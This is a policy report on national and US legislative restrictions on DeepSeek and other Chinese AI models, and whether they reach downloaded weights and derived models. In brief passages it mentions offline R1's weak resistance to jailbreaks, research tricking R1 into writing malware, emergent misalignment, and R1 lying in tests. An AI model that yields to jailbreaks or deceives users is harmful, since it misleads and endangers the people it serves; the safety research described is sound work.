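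A warning of this kind requires operators of critical infrastructure, essential services and other important information systems to rate the threat as "High" in their risk analyses and take suitable precautions, but it is not itself a ban. A separate cabinet resolution of the same day bans government use. According to NÚKIB (2025), the resolution covers ministries, other central authorities and the bodies under them, and applies to every state-owned device. It exempts local open-source models on the same terms. A scientist at a ministry's institute could therefore run R1 offline, but might not be allowed to test the app, because the agency's summary doesn't mention an exemption for research.

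Some news summaries omit these exemptions. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) accurately reports a ban on "any of the services" of DeepSeek, but a reader could easily conclude that Czech officials may not run the model either.

Universities that come under the cybersecurity law have to respond to the warning. Charles University in Prague banned DeepSeek's products for work on its own devices and on private devices connected to its network, but its *Prohibition of use of DeepSeek products* keeps the exemptions for research and open-source models. The security team at Masaryk University in Brno told its users that the warning doesn't cover models they run purely locally (CSIRT-MU's *Warning*).

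NÚKIB's reasons could support a ban on anything DeepSeek makes, but its rule is narrower. Much of the document is about China: a 2017 law that obliges citizens and organizations to support intelligence work, Communist Party influence in private companies, and a hacking campaign against the Czech foreign ministry that began in 2022. The agency also objects to a requirement that Chinese technology companies report security flaws to the government within two days. It ties these concerns to the data DeepSeek can collect, and the company can hand over only prompts it has received.

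On censorship, the agency objects that DeepSeek's products promote Chinese political narratives, but places this "beyond the justification for this warning". Downloaded weights can give the same censored answers, so exempting them would have been harder to defend if censorship had been one of the grounds for the warning.

In September 2025, NÚKIB (2025) issued a second warning, which isn't tied to any developer. It concerns sending system or user data to China or to entities based there, and letting those entities administer equipment remotely. A Czech hospital that sends prompts to Alibaba's servers in China would have to take this threat into account. If the hospital ran Qwen on its own isolated server, no data would go to China and the warning would not apply.

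### Canada and Belgium

Canada's federal measure is weaker than most reports of a "ban" imply. In February 2025, the government's chief information officer, Dominic Rochon, recommended that departments and agencies restrict "the DeepSeek chatbot on government devices". He cited concerns about the "inappropriate collection and retention of sensitive personal information" and called the step a precaution to protect government networks and data, according to the radio station CKOM. Global News reported that the restriction already applied to mobile devices managed by Shared Services Canada, the government's central IT provider.

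Rochon wrote to federal departments and agencies, so his memo doesn't bind universities. A federal laboratory may have to follow the restriction on its phones, but a recommendation about a chatbot doesn't obviously apply to model weights on a research server.

Belgium's minister for government modernization issued a circular in September 2025 banning DeepSeek in all federal government services. The circular cited the risk from data sent to DeepSeek and described the ban as preventative, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system*. The ban probably doesn't cover Belgian universities, because they answer to the country's language communities, not to the federal government.

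### Taiwan

Taiwan's ban covers more kinds of institution than the other bans. According to the Taipei Times (2025), it applies to central and local government, public schools, state-owned companies, government-endowed foundations, and organizations that work on critical infrastructure. Its legal basis is a set of principles from 2019 on products that endanger national cybersecurity.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave two reasons for the restriction when announcing it on January 31, 2025: DeepSeek's service is "a Chinese product", and using it sends data across the border and risks leaks (Taipei Times (2025)). Running the model locally removes only the second concern. Three days later, Premier Cho Jung-tai added concerns about copyright, ideological censorship and biased training data, which also apply to a downloaded copy.

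A cabinet spokeswoman said that public universities and research institutions could still use DeepSeek with approval. The science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, advised them to download the model to computers that hold no personal data. An opposition legislator, Lee Yen-hsiu, worried that such broad restrictions would hurt academic research and complained that the ministry had not explained their scope.

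It is unclear whether a university needs approval if it only wants the weights. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister, has said the rule applies only to the web and app versions. The spokeswoman did not make that distinction, so it is safer for a public university to ask first and then run the model offline.

Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security advised companies not to use the downloaded version of DeepSeek's model, and told organizations that use it for research to add their own safeguards. In its test report, *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告*, the institute judged the offline version riskier than the online one because DeepSeek supplied no separate safety filter with the weights and the model was poor at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The advice is not a legal ban, and researchers who study jailbreaks may want a model with this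 weakness.

### Privacy regulators in Italy, Germany and South Korea

Data protection authorities have acted against DeepSeek's service rather than the people who use its models. In January 2025, Italy's Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data after the company argued that European law didn't apply to it. An Italian university could still download R1 and run it on its own server, so the Taipei Times overstated the order's scope when it described it as blocking the company's "AI model" in Italy.

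In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025. She objected that DeepSeek sent German users' data to China without showing that the data had the protection European law requires. She left the two companies to decide whether to remove the app from their stores.

South Korea's privacy commission got DeepSeek to cooperate. The company suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 and restored them in April after changing how it handled personal data. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a survey of regulators' actions, concludes that companies do much better by engaging with regulators than by reacting late, and that denying a regulator's jurisdiction rarely works. South Korean ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, and the app's return to the stores didn't require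 them to lift those blocks.

None of these three privacy actions prohibits a university or research institute from running DeepSeek's weights.

### Privacy grounds and supply-chain grounds

| Government | Main ground | Who has to comply | Public universities | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, federal | National security | Federal departments and agencies | Outside the direction | Not addressed in the official summary |
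| South Australia and Victoria | National security | State public bodies | Not mentioned | Exempt on a government system, with precautions |
| Czech Republic | National security | State bodies and operators of regulated systems | Included if the cybersecurity law covers them | Exempt if the model can't contact DeepSeek |
| Canada | Privacy and network security | Users of centrally managed mobile devices; advice to other agencies | Outside the memo | Not addressed |
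| Taiwan | National security | Public bodies, state companies and critical infrastructure | Allowed with approval | Official advice to universities is to use them |
| Italy, Germany and South Korea | Data protection | DeepSeek | Not bound | Not affected |

A privacy regulator's case depends on personal data reaching the company. Italy's regulator, the Garante, can act against DeepSeek if an Italian researcher pastes interview transcripts into the DeepSeek app, but there is no transfer to object to if the researcher runs DeepSeek's R1 model on a university server. The university still has to protect the people in the transcripts, as it would if it used Llama.

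A supply-chain ban, such as the US Department of Homeland Security's order, is based on distrust of the company that made the product, so it still applies when users can show that no data leaves the building.

The Czech and Australian governments cite national security for their rules, and the Czech warning gives lengthy reasons for distrusting Chinese suppliers. But both governments mainly want to stop DeepSeek from collecting information that the Chinese state could then obtain, so an exemption for local use makes sense. A Czech ministry may therefore run R1 on an isolated server, while a US civilian agency needs an exception to do the same. The Czech position is reasonable if cutting the connection to DeepSeek removes most of the danger, but it would be much weaker if the weights contained a hidden flaw that worked offline.

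## What further limits are Congress and the administration considering?

Current federal rules mainly restrict DeepSeek, and mainly within federal agencies and contract work. Most pending bills would stay within those settings but add other Chinese developers or extend the ban to products built on their models. One bill, introduced nine days after DeepSeek released R1, would also apply to private citizens and to universities that take no federal money. The administration is considering its own measures, some of which would not require new legislation.

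### A public list for federal agencies

The smallest proposal would now change little. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes a bill that would have the White House budget office write standards for removing the DeepSeek application and its successors from agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's July 2026 order already goes further in civilian agencies because it also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models.

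The No Adversarial AI Act would cover far more developers. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, announced it on June 25, 2025, with members of both parties from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). Under the U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose recommendation later led to the DeepSeek order, would have 60 days to list all AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The budget office would have to publish the list within 180 days, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. An owner could get a product removed from the list by certifying that no foreign adversary had made it, if the council agreed.

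A public list would spare researchers some guesswork about which models count, but the bill's wording leaves its coverage unclear. It defines "foreign adversary" as a country, so read literally, the list would include AI made by the Chinese government but not AI made by Alibaba. The drafters clearly meant to include companies, because they also defined "foreign adversary entity", a term that covers any company based in one of the four countries or at least 20 percent owned by investors from them. An American startup with a large Chinese investor could therefore qualify. The bill has no clause on derivative models, and it applies to AI "provided by" a listed entity, which may not include an American firm's fine-tuned version of Qwen.

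The Senate version of the bill would give agencies 90 days to "review and consider" excluding and removing the listed AI, so an agency that considered removing Qwen and then kept it would arguably have complied. This is weaker than the ban that supporters describe. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the bill would build on the DeepSeek order by "banning all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems". The Senate version's deadlines are also out of order, because the agencies' 90 days would run out before the budget office had to publish the list.

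The research exception uses the same term as Section 1532, "scientifically valid research". Suppose the council lists Qwen, the Department of Health and Human Services decides to remove it, and a scientist at NIH's Maryland campus wants to fine-tune it on an NIH server. The health secretary, as head of the agency, would have to determine that using Qwen was "necessary" for the research and notify the budget office and two congressional committees in writing, but wouldn't need their approval. A separate exception for evaluation, training and testing would suit the Commerce Department's tests of Chinese models. A university scientist with an NIH grant wouldn't need an exception, because the bill applies only to executive agencies.

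The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that supports restrictions on Chinese AI, warned that these exceptions could become an "operational bottleneck". FDD's *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025) argues that agencies would have to petition in writing, and that cuts to the federal workforce had left few AI experts to review the petitions. It cites the federal ban on Chinese drones, where officials at several agencies reported that waiting for waivers had delayed research and operations. FDD wants clear timelines and a simpler process.

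The drone precedent is a good reason to worry, but FDD's description doesn't quite match the Senate version, which requires agencies to give notice rather than petition anyone. Delays are more likely inside the agency, as a request moves from a laboratory to the secretary's office. The bill sets no deadline for deciding on the request, so FDD's call for clear timelines still makes sense.

### Software with a Chinese model inside

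On October 1, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670. According to Zhou, it would bar the federal government from using or buying AI models developed by "foreign entities of concern" and require agencies to remove such AI from their systems. The budget office would have 60 days after enactment to write the rules.

The bill would also bar agencies from acquiring software that relies on a restricted model. The DeepSeek order already bars civilian agencies from acquiring software that relies on DeepSeek, and the bill would extend the ban to other Chinese developers. If a university group built a tool on Qwen to sort satellite images, NASA could no longer acquire it, even if Alibaba had received no money or data. The group could still publish the tool and use it for its own research.

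Zhou lists exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. "Security research" is narrower than the "scientifically valid research" in the No Adversarial AI Act. The exception should cover an agency scientist who tests whether R1 can be tricked into writing malware, but probably not one who uses Qwen to classify medical notes. It might or might not cover a study of emergent misalignment. The budget office would presumably have to settle such cases in its rules and decide who approves them.

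### Section 1651 and derivative models

The Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would bind fewer agencies than the FIREWALL Act, but its restrictions on Chinese models would extend further. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported the bill on June 15, 2026. Section 1651 is titled "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence" in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Zhou writes that it would require the Pentagon to issue guidance prohibiting the purchase, deployment or use of models associated with ten developers: DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi.

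Section 1532 lets the Secretary of Defense decide whether to cover developers other than DeepSeek. Section 1651 would remove that discretion for the ten developers it names. If Section 1651 also triggers Section 1532's limits on contractors, as its title suggests, a university group with a Pentagon contract could no longer use Qwen, Kimi or GLM for work on that contract.

The provision also covers derivative models. Zhou describes these as models whose weights, parameters or training outputs are "substantially derived" from a restricted system through fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantization or merging. Section 1532 has no such category. In AGORA's copy, it covers DeepSeek's AI and "successor" AI that DeepSeek develops, which doesn't obviously include a model that someone else makes from R1.

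The definition would clearly cover quantized copies of Qwen and the fine-tuned Qwen models in the studies of emergent misalignment, since both are still mostly Qwen. It would probably also cover a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, although the original weights came from Meta. Such a model lied much less often than R1 in Casademunt and colleagues' tests, so the definition could cover a model that shows less of the behavior that worries officials.

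The word "substantially" would be harder to apply. Two of the classifiers in Dunivin's survey of scientific papers were trained on labels from a DeepSeek model, so a strict contracting officer might call them distilled models, though they can't chat or write code. An American model trained on a small amount of Qwen's text among trillions of other words should not be covered, but someone would have to set the threshold.

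A contractor would also need to know which earlier models a model was built from, and its maker may not have recorded that. Section 1652 of the Senate bill concerns an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", apparently an inventory of what an AI product contains. Such an inventory could help with commercial products, but it would help less with a research model that an anonymous user had merged from five others and uploaded under a new name.

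Zhou mentions no research exception in Section 1651. If the provision amends Section 1532 without changing the rest of it, the Secretary could still grant case-by-case waivers for "scientifically valid research". Those waivers would matter much more than they do now, because few laboratories need DeepSeek for a Pentagon contract but many use Qwen. Each would have to show that Qwen was "necessary".

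### Senator Hawley's import ban

On January 29, 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would restrict private parties as well as the government. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Its definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which could cover even a spreadsheet.

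The bill does not specify whether downloading a file counts as importing it. It probably does, since the ban covers software and intellectual property as well as hardware. A graduate student who downloaded Qwen from a server in China could then face penalties under the 2018 export control law, which go up to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison for a willful violation. The ban does not cover owning or using a model, so a laboratory that already had the weights could apparently keep running them. It is unclear whether a later download from an American server would count as an import.

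A second part of the bill would bar Americans, permanent residents, companies and universities from intentionally doing AI research or development in China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or with a Chinese university, laboratory or company. It would also bar them from transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from such an institution. Many safety researchers privately tell a developer about a flaw before publishing it. Under this clause, a researcher who told Alibaba how to get around Qwen's safety training could be breaking the law.

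Fines for these research offenses would be up to $100 million for an institution and $1 million for an individual. Violators would also forfeit their federal contracts and grants and become ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. The bill would add the offense to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a permanent resident convicted of it could be deported.

The import ban has no research exception. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations for the ban. Because the penalty clause mentions licenses, the department could perhaps license some imports, but it would not have to license any for research.

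Senator Hawley justified the bill as "cutting China off from American ingenuity" in his office's release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. Within two weeks, Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill risked stifling innovation and hurting the technical dominance it was meant to protect. Their objection seems strongest against the import ban. An American laboratory that downloads Qwen gets for free a model that Alibaba paid to train, so stopping the download does little to keep American ingenuity from China. The limits on joint research fit Hawley's purpose better, though they would also stop work on shared safety problems.

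### The Entity List and sanctions

Another group of proposals would punish Chinese developers for copying American models. They are accused of sending huge numbers of prompts to models such as Claude and training their own models on the answers. In April, Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported on a draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that did this and consider adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List or imposing sanctions under a 1977 emergency powers law. The draft appears to be the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved with amendments on April 22, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

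The administration can add companies to the Entity List without waiting for Congress. Zhou wrote in mid-October that people had worried for two months that the government would list Chinese open-weight developers over distillation, but that it had not done so. Researchers could probably still download Qwen if Alibaba joined Zhipu on the list, since a listing mainly restricts exports. Emergency sanctions can go further and forbid all dealings with a company, though the 1977 law behind them exempts informational materials, which might protect a free download.

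Some people close to the administration would rather leave the problem to American companies. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, suggested that companies' technical defenses could reduce the need for the government to step in. Anthropic had just announced such defenses for Claude. It said they cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also acknowledged that the defenses might cause some disruption for legitimate users. Safety researchers could be among them, since one defense restricts edits to a conversation's history and some experiments require such edits.

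The administration could also act against Alibaba as it did against DeepSeek. The law behind the Homeland Security order applies to suppliers generally, so after another recommendation from the council, the department could exclude Alibaba's products from civilian agencies without a vote in Congress. The DeepSeek order went unpublished for almost three months, according to Bot Mutiny, so researchers might not hear about a new order immediately.

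### The dispute over private use

Officials had begun to warn private companies by July 2026, around the time of the reported push for a ban. A State Department spokesperson told CNBC, in remarks reproduced by Slashdot, that American companies' growing use of Chinese models "raises serious concerns". The spokesperson also said the models are designed to advance Beijing's narratives and censor dissent. Unlike most of the reasons in the Homeland Security order, this objection applies to downloaded weights as well as to the app. It is a weaker reason to restrict researchers who study the censorship, since they need a model that censors.

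The main arguments for leaving private use alone are cost and the lack of American substitutes. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee, which are investigating the companies, accepted part of this argument in a joint report. They found that companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. A ban would leave many users with a more expensive or worse model, and it would be hard to enforce.

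Reuters reported in November on a plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The plan looks like an attempt to satisfy both sides. Companies might well respond by dropping the models to avoid a congressional investigation like the one prompted by Airbnb's use of Qwen.

The plan concerns companies, so it might not bind universities, but it could still affect their research. Tinker, the commercial fine-tuning service used for *Conditional misalignment*, offers Qwen. If Tinker had to disclose this and decided to drop the model, laboratories that can't host Qwen themselves would lose access to it. A research exception wouldn't help them, because Tinker would have made that choice without any rule against their research.

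### The House committees' recommendations

The committees published their joint report on November 20, 2026, two days after Reuters described the disclosure plan. They had spent seven months on it, with document requests, classified briefings and closed roundtables that included academic researchers. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees caution American companies against embedding Chinese models in their products. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. These companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory.

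The recommendations fall into five groups:

- build an American alternative;
- find out which models are running and where;
- share information about threats and strengthen defenses;
- impose costs on developers that illicitly extract capabilities from American models;
- set durable rules and work with allies.

None of the five groups is specifically about academic research or has a general ban as its stated aim. The third is the longest, which fits the committees' concern about Chinese models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. Some of the others could still affect universities. An effort to find out which models are in use could extend to federally funded laboratories, and "durable rules" might include purchasing bans like those in the pending bills.

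An American alternative to Chinese models would help researchers the most, if it came in the right sizes. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined whether US strategy leaves Americans to choose between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. On the day the report came out, The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans had urged Trump to back low-cost American models. Congress was already working on a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September.

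Companies are also releasing new American open-weight models. In early October the startup Reflection AI published its first, Beam, which according to Zhou has 501 billion weights, with 23 billion active for each query. Beam may suit a company that wants a coding assistant, but it is of little use to a laboratory with one graphics processor, which would need a substitute for Qwen's smaller models.

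The committees also argue that Chinese models may become harder to get. Newer licenses require some big companies to negotiate separate agreements with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to the country's strongest models. Researchers who depend on future versions of Qwen could therefore lose access because of a decision in China, regardless of US policy, though the weights they have already downloaded would keep working.

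### What lapses in January 2027

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again and start over in committee. None of the bills in the table had become law as of the latest reports.

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | What it covers | Research exception | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
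| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | Listed AI from four countries | Yes, if the agency head finds the AI necessary and gives notice | In committee in both chambers |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies, and in effect their software suppliers | Models from "foreign entities of concern" and software that relies on them | Security research only | Introduced October 1, 2026 |
| Section 1651 | The Pentagon, and probably its contractors | Ten Chinese developers and derivative models | None reported, but Section 1532's waiver may apply | Through Senate committee; House has passed its own defense bill |
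| Hawley's bill | Anyone importing AI; US persons doing joint research | AI developed or produced in China, and research with Chinese institutions | None | In Senate committee |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Depends on the sanctions chosen | Foreign entities that copy American models | Not reported | Approved by House committee, April 2026 |

The No Adversarial AI Act has been pending since June 2025. Policy Soup's bill tracker (*No Adversarial AI Act*, 2025) lists the House version in the Oversight Committee, and in October 2026 Moolenaar was still describing what it would do "if passed". Hawley's bill has been in the Judiciary Committee even longer, according to Policy Soup. With so little time left in this Congress, both will almost certainly lapse as separate bills, and the FIREWALL Act probably will too.

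Section 1651 has a better chance because it is part of the annual defense act, which Congress passes nearly every year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate committee had produced another, according to a comparison by Cooper and Burke. The two chambers still have to agree on a single text and could drop or rewrite Section 1651. Last year's act became law on December 18, so a similar schedule would settle the matter about two weeks before the Congress ends.

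A stalled bill can also become law as part of the defense act. In August 2025, the House Rules Committee (2025) received an amendment with the same kind of list as the No Adversarial AI Act and the same exception for scientifically valid research. Congress didn't adopt the list, but Section 1532 of the defense act, enacted that December, allows waivers on grounds very similar to that exception. Section 6604 of the same act, the rule for intelligence agencies, describes DeepSeek's products in the same words as the small DeepSeek bill.

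The end of the Congress does not affect Section 1532, the Homeland Security order or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The administration could also go ahead with a disclosure rule or new Entity List entries in January, if existing law gives it the authority.

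## Do the bans reach weights run on a researcher's own machine, and models built from them?

Most rules in force don't mention derivative models, and many don't mention weights. Their drafters often had a phone app in mind, so a single noun in a rule can determine whether it covers a copy of R1 on a researcher's own machine.

### What four common phrases cover

Section 1532 bans AI "developed by" DeepSeek from Pentagon contract work, and that wording covers DeepSeek's weights on any machine, including a researcher's own. AGORA's copy of the section uses a 2020 law's definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A contractor who loads R1 and prompts it for contract work has clearly used such a system, though one could argue that an unused file on a disk is not yet one.

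A ban on DeepSeek's applications probably doesn't cover its weights. An "application" is ordinarily a program that people open and use. Weights can't run by themselves, so a researcher loads them with separate software, usually an open-source program that DeepSeek didn't write. UBC expressly permits the downloaded model. George Mason University doesn't mention weights. It bars "DeepSeek AI, or any other application developed by DeepSeek", and the word "other" implies that "DeepSeek AI" is itself an application.

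The Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 also distinguishes applications from models. In Bill Sponsor's copy, Section 1637, which concerns competition in AI purchasing, defines an "artificial intelligence application" as a product, program or service that uses AI. It separately defines a "foundation model" as one with at least a billion weights that is useful in many contexts. These definitions show that drafters can name models separately when they want to, but they apply only to that section of a bill that isn't yet law, so they don't settle what "application" means in Virginia's order.

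A ban on DeepSeek's "service" is the easiest to apply, because someone who runs downloaded weights doesn't use it.

A ban that covers devices or networks must also specify what people may not use on them. According to Idaho's account, the Energy Department's rule explicitly includes downloadable weights, so having R1 on a covered server breaks it. George Mason also bans DeepSeek on its equipment and networks, but if its notice means only applications, a server with R1's weights is probably allowed.

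Such rules usually don't cover private laptops, although Texas A&M's and George Mason's extend to some uses of personal devices. At George Mason, paying an employee a stipend to use a personal device at work doesn't make it university equipment.

### Six cases

The table applies each phrase to six things a researcher might have. It assumes the rule names the Chinese developer and applies to the researcher's work. The last column also assumes that the rule names weights, as Idaho says the Energy Department's does, and that it covers the university server. "Settled" means the text is clear, "likely" means one reading is clearly better, and "open" means both readings are reasonable.

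| Case | AI "developed by" the company | The company's "applications" | The company's "service" | The company's products or weights on a covered device or network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek weights on a personal laptop | Covered (settled) | Not covered (likely) | Not covered (settled) | Not covered (settled), unless the rule includes personal devices or the laptop uses a covered network |
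| The same weights on a university server | Covered (settled) | Not covered (likely) | Not covered (settled) | Covered (settled) |
| The same model hosted by a US cloud company | Covered (settled) | Not covered (likely) | Not covered (likely) | Open |
| A Llama model distilled from a DeepSeek model, run locally | Covered if DeepSeek trained it (settled); otherwise not covered (likely) | Not covered (likely) | Not covered (settled) | Covered if DeepSeek trained it (settled); otherwise not covered (likely) |
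| A US product fine-tuned from a Chinese base | Open | Not covered (likely) | Not covered (likely) | Open |
| A dataset of a Chinese model's outputs | Not covered (likely) | Not covered (settled) | Not covered (settled), though collecting the data through the service is | Not covered (likely) |

Section 1532 restricts contractors only in their Pentagon work, so it doesn't cover every private laptop with R1 on it.

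It is hard to tell whether device and network rules cover a copy of DeepSeek's model hosted by a cloud company, because the weights stay in the company's data center and only prompts and answers cross the campus network. A rule against keeping the model on a university device wouldn't cover this use, but a rule against "accessing" the model over the network might.

A dataset of R1's answers doesn't fit the definition of AI in Section 1532, because text makes no predictions or decisions. But a Pentagon contractor who runs R1 to generate training examples for the contract has used R1. A contractor who downloads examples that somebody else generated probably hasn't used it.

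The Homeland Security order's wider phrase, "developed using DeepSeek implementations", doesn't fit any of the four columns. Besides American products that run R1, it could include a model trained on R1's answers. Read literally, it could even include ordinary software that an R1-based coding assistant helped write.

Text proposed in the Senate would require companies that sell AI models to the government to certify that they had used no training data "obtained from, derived from, or processed by" a Chinese military company. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is on the Pentagon's list of such companies, so the requirement could cover a dataset generated with Qwen, even if the model trained on it was American.

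### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A researcher who uses LoRA can publish only those changes, in a small separate file, so anyone who runs the result has to load the original weights too. A LoRA version of R1 therefore includes DeepSeek's own weights, and it would be very hard to argue that a contractor who ran it wasn't using DeepSeek's AI. A quantized copy is nearly as clear a case, because it has the same weights at lower precision.

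Full fine-tuning is less clear because it can change every weight. The result could still count as the Chinese developer's AI with modifications, or the American company could count as its developer, since that company chose the training data, paid for the extra training and released the product. Section 1532 doesn't specify how much work makes someone a model's developer.

Distillation trains one model on another's answers and doesn't need the other model's weights. If a team trains a Llama model on R1's answers, the resulting file contains Llama's weights, as changed by that training, and none of R1's. The two models can differ in size and design. The new model picks up R1's behavior, but may do so unevenly. Taboga argues that a model trained this way learns its teacher's answers but not how the teacher recovers from mistakes during long tasks.

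Whether Section 1532 covers a distilled model probably depends on who distilled it. DeepSeek trained and released the best-known Llama models distilled from R1, so under the section they are AI "developed by" DeepSeek, although Meta trained the Llama weights they started from. If a university group used the same method to make a nearly identical model, "developed by" would probably not cover it.

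### American products with Chinese bases

These questions already affect commercial products. In March 2026, users of the American coding tool Cursor spotted references to Kimi in its new Composer 2 model and pressed the company to explain. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model.

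Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), the company started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, but its own training accounted for 85% of the total compute.

A laboratory that uses either version to write code for a Pentagon contract doesn't break Section 1532's automatic ban, because the ban doesn't cover Moonshot. If the Secretary of Defense issued guidance against Moonshot's AI, the laboratory would have to decide whether Composer counted as Moonshot's AI or Cursor's, which would be an open question.

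A Pentagon contractor already has to decide this for another American model, Cogito v2.1. Bruckner (2026) notes in *One Token Is Enough* that Deep Cogito, a San Francisco startup, trained it from a DeepSeek V3 base. A contractor could argue that Deep Cogito developed the model, and a contracting officer could reply that DeepSeek did most of the development. The ban's text supports both views. In civilian agencies, the Homeland Security order probably covers Cogito v2.1, because starting from DeepSeek's weights is a fairly clear case of developing a product "using" DeepSeek's work.

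### "Successor" and "substantially derived"

Section 1532 covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". The commas suggest that "developed by" applies to both the original and the successor, so "successor artificial intelligence" most naturally means DeepSeek's later models, such as a replacement for R1. The phrase would also stop DeepSeek from escaping the ban by renaming its products.

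A broader reading would treat Cogito v2.1 as a successor because it descends from DeepSeek V3. This reading seems weaker, because DeepSeek didn't develop Cogito. Section 1651 of the Senate's next defense bill also counts against it, since the section would explicitly add derivative models. That is only modest evidence, because drafters sometimes spell out what they think a law already covers. The hardest case is a new company that DeepSeek's former staff might start with copies of its models. If High Flyer supported the company, its AI would be covered even if it didn't count as a successor. Without that support, it would be unclear whether the AI was covered.

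Section 1651 would cover models "substantially derived" from a restricted one, according to Zhou. To apply this, officials would need a way to measure how much of one model derives from another, and each obvious measure has a problem.

Officials could set a threshold based on the share of a model's computing that went into its base. Assuming that all the computing Cursor didn't use for its own training went into the base, that share fell from about 25% in Composer 2 to 15% in Composer 2.5. A 20% threshold would cover Composer 2 and exempt Composer 2.5, though both started from the same weights. A company could also get below the threshold by using more computing for its own training, whether or not this changed anything that worried officials.

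They could compare behavior instead, but a model can behave like one it doesn't descend from. Nvidia made one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, yet Bruckner found that its answers to simple prompts were closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama model's. A behavioral test might therefore classify an American model with an American base as Chinese, and might also miss the Chinese base of a heavily retrained model.

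The most workable test for fine-tuned, merged and quantized models is probably whether they started from a restricted model's weights. It would treat both versions of Composer alike, and someone with the weights of both the restricted model and the model being tested could often check it. But it is strict, because a model would stay restricted no matter how much later training it received. It would also not cover distillation, which Section 1651 explicitly does.

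For distillation, officials could limit the share of training examples that came from the restricted model. They would have to rely on the developer's records, because the finished weights don't contain a list of the training data. The dispute over copying of American models shows how little outsiders can establish. Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3. Even with a count of the exchanges, Anthropic can't calculate what share of K3's training data came from them.

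### How to find out where a model came from

The usual starting point is the model card, a page that the maker writes and publishes with the weights. It often names the base model, the training data and the license, but the maker may omit details or not know them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) warns that the recorded origins of fine-tuned models rest on such self-reports, which nobody can verify.

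The configuration file that comes with the weights gives the model's design, including the number of layers and their width. If a supposedly new model matches Qwen in every dimension, a reviewer should ask why. A match doesn't prove that the model was built from Qwen's weights, because developers copy each other's designs and then train their own weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, uses an architecture based on DeepSeek V3's. Anyone can also edit the names in a configuration file.

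The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is another clue. People who fine-tune a model usually keep its tokenizer because the weights depend on it. A distilled model usually keeps the tokenizer of its own base, so a Llama model trained on R1's answers would still split text as Llama does. A customer of a hosted model can't see the tokenizer but can compare the token counts on the bill with those from known tokenizers.

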